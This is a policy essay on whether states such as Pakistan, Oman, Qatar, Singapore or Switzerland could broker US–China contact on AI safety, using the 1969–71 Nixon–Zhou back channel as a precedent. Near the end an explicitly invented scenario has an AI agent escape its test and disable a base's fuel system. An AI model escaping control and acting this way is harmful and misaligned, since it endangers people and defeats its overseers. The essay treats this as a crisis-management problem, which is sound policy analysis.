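Even a well-staffed hotline is useless if the other side does not answer. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after American and Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried the Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China also suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

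Karson and Koh therefore recommend a civilian channel that both sides use for routine exchanges between emergencies. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise calls for "a habit of talking". Such a habit would help against confusion and inexperience, but it would do less when a government refuses to answer to show displeasure.

### What private experts have added

Experts kept talking during the two years when the governments did not. Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West. Several ideas now in official use circulated among experts first. Ruhl (2024) argued for a hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, a few weeks after Geneva. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed technical exchanges on evaluating AI, a dialogue on terminology, joint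 or parallel exercises, and ways to communicate about incidents. She also warned that one side could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Bessent's speech in November covered two of her four proposals. This does not prove that experts persuaded anyone, since the Cold War had already made a hotline an obvious idea.

Scientists in the two countries also seem to see similar dangers. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Such agreement makes official talks easier because the two sides can start from findings that each reached separately.

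Experts may overestimate what officials can do with their ideas. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety, to rate 12 topics for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The topics rated highest for feasibility and value combined were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk.

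The survey covered only thirteen people, most of whom Kimmel already knew, and included no Chinese officials. The former officials may also be generalising from years when neither government took AI risk very seriously. Still, they have seen many agreements with China fail, and their doubts are about whether governments will act. Scientists are not especially well placed to judge that.

Private experts can compare risk assessments and testing methods without committing their governments, much as academics gave Israel deniability in Norway in 1993. But they can't tell Beijing whether an American agency ordered a cyberattack or promise that a government will show restraint.

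### Where direct contact could fail

American and Chinese officials and scientists can compare risks and test methods without a third party as long as they keep meeting. A third party can't make up for weak reporting inside either country, because it can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. It could still help in three situations.

One need would arise in a crisis if China stopped taking American calls to show its anger. It might still accept a warning from a third state, because listening to that state would not look like forgiving Washington. A third party would be less useful here than it was between the United States and Iran, since the American ambassador in Beijing could deliver the same warning. It would matter mostly if one government refused to be seen dealing with the other, or if the third party had technical staff whom both sides already knew. The arrangement would also have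 to exist beforehand, and it might have to work in less than a day if an AI system were out of control. The Swiss could carry a letter and a reply between Washington and Tehran within a day in 2020 because they had been doing this work for forty years.

It is harder when the line works but the other side doesn't believe the message. Suppose an American AI system disables part of a Chinese port, and Washington says it lost control of the system, as it would also say if it had ordered the attack. A third party that only repeats the claim adds nothing, as Kydd's argument about mediators implies. It would need its own evidence. Perhaps its experts could examine the system's logs and report only whether they fit the American account. Washington might prefer this to showing China the logs, but it would still be letting foreigners see how one of its most advanced systems works. China would have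 to trust both the experts' skill and their honesty, and few states could provide such experts at short notice.

A third party might be most useful when neither side can be seen to ask first. In November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Each had taken much the same position in Washington in September (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). But China's foreign ministry has also dismissed calls from American AI companies to slow down, and warned against spreading panic. If either government privately wanted a slower pace, proposing one would suggest that it feared losing the race, and the other might speed up.

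A third state could put the idea forward as its own. It could also ask each government privately whether it would accept a particular limit if the other did, and reveal the answers only if both said yes. Oman did something similar, though less neatly, before the Muscat talks, but its messages were too optimistic. Such optimism would be more dangerous in AI safety. The Americans and Iranians could find out the truth by meeting, but a government that slowed its AI research because it trusted the other's promise too much might not discover the mistake for months.

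## Interested broker or neutral host for AI safety contact

Anyone who wants Washington and Beijing to use a state like Oman or Qatar for AI safety contact, and not a neutral state like Switzerland, has to defend five premises:

1. The two governments will sometimes need a third party.
2. What stops them is disbelief, or the political cost of talking, and not the lack of a place to meet.
3. States with ties to the parties and a stake in the outcome remove that obstacle better than neutral states do.
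4. Some small state has such ties to both Washington and Beijing and can handle the technical content.
5. That state's own interests in AI do not make it unsuitable.

A premise may hold for only some kinds of message. There is also a precedent in Pakistan, an interested state that carried the secret messages between the United States and China from 1969 to 1971 that led to President Nixon's visit.

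### Pakistan's secret channel, 1969–1971

The United States did not recognise the People's Republic of China in 1969, but the two countries' ambassadors had been meeting since 1955, first in Geneva and then in Warsaw. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 9 July 1971 records China's premier, Zhou Enlai, complaining that 136 meetings had produced no result. In Warsaw in January 1970, the Americans offered to send an envoy to Beijing, and the Chinese accepted a month later. Then American troops entered Cambodia, and contact stopped for a time.

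Nixon was already using Pakistan as a back channel too. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, discussed this role with Pakistan's ambassador, Agha Hilaly, in December 1969, according to the State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. In October 1970 Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to tell the Chinese that he would send a senior representative for secret talks. In LAist's *Diplomat Offers Glimpse Behind Closed Doors*, Kissinger's aide Winston Lord said that he and Kissinger usually gave a message to Hilaly, who sent it to Yahya, who sent it on to Zhou and Mao Zedong.

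Zhou replied in December that an envoy would be welcome to discuss Taiwan. He said this was the first American message to come "from a Head thru a Head to a Head", and that China attached importance to it because Pakistan was a great friend. The exchange appears in a White House chronology by Rodman (1971), *Who Invited Whom?*. Pakistan was also an American ally through two Cold War alliances, so it was close to both sides rather than neutral.

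Kissinger tried other routes, including the Romanian government and a French friend, Jean Sainteny, who had contacts at the Chinese embassy in Paris (Burr 2002, *Negotiating U.S.-Chinese Rapprochement*). Like Pakistan, Romania had good relations with both Washington and Beijing, but it belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. Lord told the oral history project ADST that Pakistan had the advantage of being a friend to both sides with "no danger of Russian involvement". Romania also hoped for American nuclear technology in return for its help.

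The Romanian channel was still useful. In January 1971 Romania's ambassador delivered a message from Zhou almost identical to the one Yahya had sent. Kissinger (1971), in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, told Nixon that it therefore "validates" the Pakistani message. Neither broker had to be fully reliable, because they were unlikely to have made the same mistake.

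China also tried Norway. In February 1971 a deputy foreign minister asked Ole Aalgaard, the Norwegian ambassador in Beijing, to pass his remarks to the Americans, and hoped that Norway would continue to be a channel. Aalgaard had suggested himself as a go-between on a visit to Washington three months earlier. But John Holdridge, who worked for Kissinger, thought Aalgaard's reports were "probably colored by his desire to play an intermediary role". He wrote this in a memo about Norwegian views of China's Vietnam policy, which is quoted in a note to Haig's *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Haig)*. Richard Armitage later made much the same complaint about the Swiss ambassador in Tehran. Norway was in NATO and Switzerland was neutral, but both ambassadors seemed too eager to be intermediaries.

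### What Pakistan could not do

By the dates Rodman and Burr give, five messages sent through the channel between December 1970 and June 1971 took two to twenty days to arrive. Zhou also took more than three months to answer the American message that reached him on 5 January. This was fast enough for planning a visit but would be too slow for a warning about an AI system out of control.

Passing messages through Yahya could also make them less clear. On 10 July 1971 Zhou said that Nixon's first message through Yahya had linked American withdrawal from Indochina to better relations with China. Kissinger replied that he did not understand what Zhou had in mind, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for that day. Yahya had delivered some of Nixon's early messages orally, so there may have been no agreed text to consult. Zhou had been more careful in April, when he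 asked Yahya to convey his words "verbatim" (*Message from Premier Zhou Enlai 4 21 71*).

Yahya's government vouched for Kissinger a little. Before he arrived in Beijing on 9 July, the head of Yahya's National Security Council told the Chinese that Kissinger was coming with a "frank and sincere attitude". Zhou could soon judge Kissinger's sincerity for himself, so the Pakistanis, like the Omanis in 2012, mainly had to be right about whether a meeting was worth holding.

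Kissinger's agenda for that first meeting included a new channel "not dependent on the goodwill or the upheavals in third countries". Zhou said that China would still use Yahya when necessary, because "one shouldn't break the bridge after crossing it". Kissinger agreed to send some messages through Yahya out of politeness, but said there were "things which we don't want to say through friends, no matter how trustworthy". Within weeks a secret direct channel in Paris had largely replaced Pakistan's, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University.

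In Beijing, Kissinger raised a subject close to AI safety. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating an agreement to prevent technical accidents from starting a war, and he offered to discuss something similar with China. He proposed sending the details to China's ambassador in Paris rather than to Yahya. Zhou said China was not interested for the time being. Even at the height of Pakistan's success as a broker, the Americans preferred to discuss technical accidents with China directly.

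Using Yahya also raised a moral problem. In March 1971 his army began a campaign of mass killing in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. American consular officials there privately criticised their government's silence. The National Security Archive finds that Nixon and Kissinger stayed quiet partly because Yahya was providing their link to China. On a policy paper dated 28 April, the day after Zhou's message reached the White House, Nixon wrote, "To all hands. Don't squeeze Yahya at this time" (reproduced in Gandhi (2002), *The Tilt*). Nixon had other reasons to protect Yahya, who was an ally against the Soviet Union, India's friend. But a government that depends on one broker may find it hard to criticise that broker, and using two would reduce the problem.

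### Whether a third party is needed at all

The Pakistani case gives the first premise some support. The two governments could have continued talking in Warsaw but chose not to. Kissinger called Warsaw "a very public place", and he wanted to avoid the State Department, which the ambassadors' instructions went through. According to the State Department's history, he and Nixon did not tell the secretary of state about the exchange.

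But in 1971 neither government had an embassy in the other's capital, and today both do. A third party would help mainly when one side isn't answering calls, when one side doesn't believe the other, or when neither dares to be the first to propose restraint. Those situations are rare, but the first two are most likely in a crisis, when a mistake would do the most harm.

In the last situation, the main obstacle is the political damage that contact could cause. In 1971 neither side wanted to look like the one asking for a presidential visit. When the Romanian message arrived, Nixon wrote that "we may appear too eager" and told Kissinger to wait. The final announcement said that Zhou knew of Nixon's "expressed desire" to visit and had invited him, so each side could say the other had initiated the visit. They were still arguing over this three months later, when Rodman went through the record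 for Kissinger and concluded that both had taken the initiative.

Washington also had Yahya make a suggestion without saying it came from Washington. The CIA's *Recent Messages Between US and PRC* includes a point that Yahya was to give Zhou as his own opinion. A broker could propose a limit on AI development in the same way, though the other side would probably guess where the idea came from.

Zhou gave the best reason to doubt that a broker can do much about disbelief. He told Kissinger that the Warsaw talks had failed over "whether there is an intention to solve problems", not because they were official. Both governments had that intention in 1971 because both feared the Soviet Union. Pakistan helped them act on it, but they would probably have found another route. In 1965 a broker could not have persuaded either government to want better relations.

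### When a room is enough

The second premise mostly fails for comparing risk assessments and testing methods. For that work, American and Chinese scientists need a comfortable place to meet, visas, interpreters and some privacy. Most people who have written about a third country's role in AI safety have proposed that it provide these things.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advised organisers of unofficial meetings between American, Chinese and other experts to choose a "relatively 'neutral'" location. It suggested Singapore or Switzerland, because each has fairly good relations with both powers. It also recommended funding from sources that favour neither side, and participants from other countries, so that outsiders are less likely to see the meeting as part of the US–China contest. In this proposal, the host country provides a venue but does not carry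 messages or vouch for anyone.

They also warn that a safety meeting can spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, and suggest keeping technical specifics out of the discussion. This advice suits a seminar, but officials trying to explain an accident would need those specifics.

Singapore hosted such a meeting in April 2025. Researchers from American and Chinese universities and companies, among others, attended, and in May they published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It also identifies work, such as some verification methods, that competitors could share because it gives none of them much advantage. The participants did not commit any government to anything, but they agreed on a list of problems, which would help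 officials who later had to discuss them.

In *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?*, Wiaterek comes closer to proposing a broker. He suggests a study week at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific body, a forum for American and Chinese scientists every six months or so, and talks hosted by the Pope where officials would negotiate a binding agreement. Wiaterek cites the Vatican's part in the 1984 treaty between Chile and Argentina and in the 2014 rapprochement between Cuba and the United States, and argues that the Vatican's strength is having no military or economic ambitions in AI.

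Wiaterek acknowledges that the Vatican cannot enforce an agreement, that AI companies are partly independent of their governments, and that Beijing and the Vatican have no formal diplomatic ties. The scientific meetings are realistic, but Singapore can already host them. The missing ties are a serious problem for official talks, because the Vatican recognises Taiwan, and Beijing has no diplomatic relations with states that do.

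Nobody seems to have publicly proposed Oman, Qatar or Norway for AI safety contact between the United States and China. The case for them rests on their records in other disputes.

### Friends of the listener

The third premise combines a broker's ties with its stake in the outcome, which the earlier cases separate. Ties give a broker access to leaders, which helped Oman with Khamenei and Pakistan with Mao. A stake in avoiding war gives a broker a reason to persist, but it can also make the broker less believable.

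Kydd's results also count against the premise for the messages that matter most here. "It was an accident" and "we will slow down if you do" are claims about good faith, and a government can believe a biased mediator about such claims only if the mediator leans towards that government. Beijing could therefore believe a friend of China about American promises, but Washington could not believe the same mediator about Chinese ones.

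In 1971 Pakistan was, unusually, a friend of both the United States and China. Two brokers could achieve something similar if each were close to one side and they compared what they had heard. Kissinger did a simple version of this when he used the Romanian message to check the Pakistani one. A neutral state could also be believed if it strongly objected to either side cheating the other, but it would need a way to detect cheating, which neutrality alone does not provide. So the premise holds for states with access to the leaders concerned, but not for interested states in general.

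### Seven candidates

Small states with ties to both powers are easier to find than a comparison with 1971 might suggest, because most small states now trade heavily with China and rely on the United States for security or technology. The Gulf states, Norway and Singapore have also invested in AI companies, using the same wealth that lets them pay for diplomacy. Several have joined Pax Silica, a group the United States launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and other materials for AI.

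| State | Ties to Washington | Ties to Beijing | Interests in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | American access to its bases, but two threats from Trump in 2026 to bomb it | Sells China most of its crude oil | Its sovereign fund invested in xAI in 2024; little AI industry of its own |
| Qatar | Al Udeid air base; American security promise of 2025 | Gas contracts lasting decades | Its sovereign fund invested in xAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025; joined Pax Silica in January 2026 |
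| Norway | NATO ally | Normal since 2016, after a six-year freeze over a Nobel Peace Prize | Its oil fund owns shares in American and Chinese technology companies, including Nvidia |
| Singapore | American ships and aircraft use its bases | China is its largest trading partner | Its sovereign fund GIC invested in Anthropic in 2025; joined Pax Silica in December 2025; has an AI safety institute |
| United Arab Emirates | Hosts American forces; imports advanced American chips | Fellow member of the BRICS group; hosts Alibaba data centres | Large data centres; state-backed investment in OpenAI; joined Pax Silica in January 2026 |
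| Switzerland | Represents American interests in Iran | Free-trade agreement since 2014 | Strong universities, which released an open model in 2025 |
| Vatican | Full diplomatic relations | No formal relations; recognises Taiwan | No known commercial stake |

Oman has the best record of bringing enemies together in secret, but Washington's anger over the Strait of Hormuz has weakened its position for now. It also has few people who could follow a technical argument about an AI system. Qatar has better access to the White House, but its contacts in Beijing are mostly about gas, and nothing in its record suggests that it can reach Xi Jinping as Oman's Sultan Qaboos could reach Khamenei.

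In 1971, Beijing asked Norway, alone among the candidates, to carry messages to Washington. But China froze political contacts with Norway in 2010, after a committee appointed by the Norwegian parliament gave the Nobel Peace Prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. Norway also belongs to NATO, which the United States leads. It could be a good host for scientists, and perhaps one of a pair of brokers, but on its own it would have trouble convincing Beijing that an American claim was true.

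Pakistan fits the fourth premise better than most of the seven. It is close to China, and its army chief has become close to Trump. But it has no more technical expertise than Oman, and China is its main arms supplier. Beijing would trust Pakistan's judgment of whether the other side had acted in good faith more than Washington would.

Singapore comes closest to meeting all the requirements for hosting AI safety contact. It has long experience of dealing with the American and Chinese governments, and it has hosted sensitive meetings, including Trump's 2018 meeting with North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. It also has officials and scientists who work on AI safety. Its weakness is its location, because in a war over Taiwan the United States might ask to use its bases for American ships, and Beijing would care a great deal whether Singapore agreed.

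The United Arab Emirates has the most technical capacity of the Gulf candidates but also the largest problem with the fifth premise. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* reports that Gulf states want to be a "neutral AI hub" where rival powers can operate. The Emirati company G42 sold sensitive China-linked holdings to reassure Washington, then received $1.5 billion from Microsoft and agreed with OpenAI to build a one-gigawatt data centre project in Abu Dhabi. In October 2025 Alibaba opened its second data centre in Dubai.

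These interests would hardly matter if the Emirates were passing on a warning about a runaway system, which it would want everyone to get, but they would matter a great deal in talks on slowing AI development. Negotiators setting a limit on computing power would have to decide whether machines in Abu Dhabi counted, and the Emirates would have to bargain for itself, as Oman did over its waters in the Strait of Hormuz. Washington could also threaten to withhold chips. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred shipments of Nvidia's best chips to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and the Trump administration later reversed this, so both Gulf governments know how much depends on American approval.

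Shares in AI companies are a smaller difficulty, but they still call for rules. A state whose fund owns part of Anthropic would learn valuable information from confidential test results, and Beijing might suspect it of protecting its investment. The state could keep its diplomats apart from its fund managers, or avoid handling test results. Norway's fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies on both sides, which gives it less reason to favour any one of them. Chip supply and data centres are harder for a state to give up in order to mediate.

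### A hypothetical: the agent nobody ordered

The following case is invented. Chinese and American warships are facing each other near Taiwan. Beijing has recalled its ambassador and stopped answering American calls, and Washington has expelled Chinese diplomats. A Chinese company is testing an AI agent it built to find weaknesses in computer networks. The agent escapes from the test and shuts down the fuel system of an American base on Guam. American commanders think this may be the start of an attack. China's leaders want to tell Washington that nobody ordered the shutdown.

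If the United States and China used Switzerland, the Chinese foreign ministry would give a note to the Swiss ambassador, who would send it to Washington in code. The Americans could have it within hours if both governments had already accepted this role for the Swiss. Switzerland could confirm that the foreign ministry handed over the note, and when, but not whether the ministry knows what China's armed forces have been doing.

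Now suppose they use Qatar. Its prime minister calls a senior official in Beijing and asks who approved the message, whether the military agrees with it, and what China will do to stop the agent. He then calls the White House. If his contacts are good enough, he can report that China's top leaders stand behind the message and sound alarmed. Qatar also leans towards Washington, so it has some reason not to help Beijing deceive the Americans. But a war would threaten Qatar's gas sales in East Asia, so a White House official might reasonably think the prime minister would call the incident an accident whether or not it was one.

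Washington most needs to know whether the agent escaped, and it cannot learn this through either route, because China would say that it had whether or not this was true. If the Americans initially thought there was a 30% chance of an accident, the message should leave their estimate at 30%, however trustworthy the carrier.

Evidence from the agent's logs could change that. Suppose that independent experts would find the logs consistent with an accident 90% of the time if it was one, and 20% of the time if the attack was deliberate and China had forged them. If the experts report that the logs fit, the chance of an accident becomes

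(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.66.

If China could produce convincing forgeries half the time, the same report would raise the chance to only 44%. The value of the finding depends on how hard the logs are to fake, and neither a Swiss nor a Qatari diplomat can judge that difficulty.

| What Washington needs to know | Swiss carrier | Qatari broker | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|
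| Does the message come from the Chinese government? | Yes, it can confirm who handed it over | Yes, if it reaches senior officials | Not their job |
| Do China's top leaders stand behind it? | Probably not | Perhaps, depending on its contacts | Not their job |
| Did the agent escape without orders? | No | No | They can say whether the evidence fits, but cannot rule out a secret order |
| Will the shutdown instructions work? | No | No | Yes, if they can test them on a copy |

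Shutdown instructions may be the most useful thing for either state to carry. Like Iran's promise in 2020 to stop after one missile attack, they are easy to check. China could send a way to disable the agent, and the Americans could see whether it worked. They would want experts to test it first, since an enemy could hide a second attack in it. If it worked, it would not prove that the first attack was an accident, but it would give Washington a reason to wait before retaliating.

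If the agent were American and the frightened government Chinese, Qatar's leaning toward the United States would be a disadvantage. Beijing would be more likely to believe Pakistan, and the experts would be just as necessary.

### Separate jobs for host, broker and experts

A venue, access to leaders and technical judgement are separate needs, so the two governments could get each from a different source. The United States and Iran already got the first two from different sources at Bürgenstock. AI safety contact would add a technical staff that answers to neither the host nor the brokers.

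The host could be Switzerland or Singapore. It would keep a secure building ready, with equipment that both sides had inspected, and admit the necessary people quickly. Keeping the contact private would take work. Zhou told Kissinger that in a third country's capital, "no matter how much care is taken, secrecy is hard to maintain".

Two states could act as brokers, one with good access in each capital. They would confirm that an envoy or message had the leaders' backing, and put forward ideas that neither power wanted to propose itself. The civil-war evidence suggests keeping the number of brokers small.

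The experts would need enough skill to examine a leading AI system, and both governments would have to approve them by name. The governments could also agree on the questions in advance. The experts might report only "consistent with an accident", "not consistent" or "cannot tell", and give both sides the answer at the same time. This would protect most of the technical detail, but the experts would still have to see the logs. Finding enough acceptable experts could be the hardest part, because most people with the right skills work for American or Chinese institutions, or for allies of one side.

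Keeping the experts separate from the brokers also protects the brokers' access. A broker that announced that China's logs were false could expect to lose its access in Beijing, much as Norway risked the parties' trust by monitoring the ceasefire in Sri Lanka. Singapore could probably host and supply some of the experts, but it should not then also be a broker.

The arrangement would be clumsy for everyday use and slower than the direct incident channel, so it would be a backup for when either side was unwilling to answer that channel. It would need regular rehearsals with real staff and simulated accidents. Washington and Beijing would also have to set it up together in a calm period, when neither was likely to feel much need for it.
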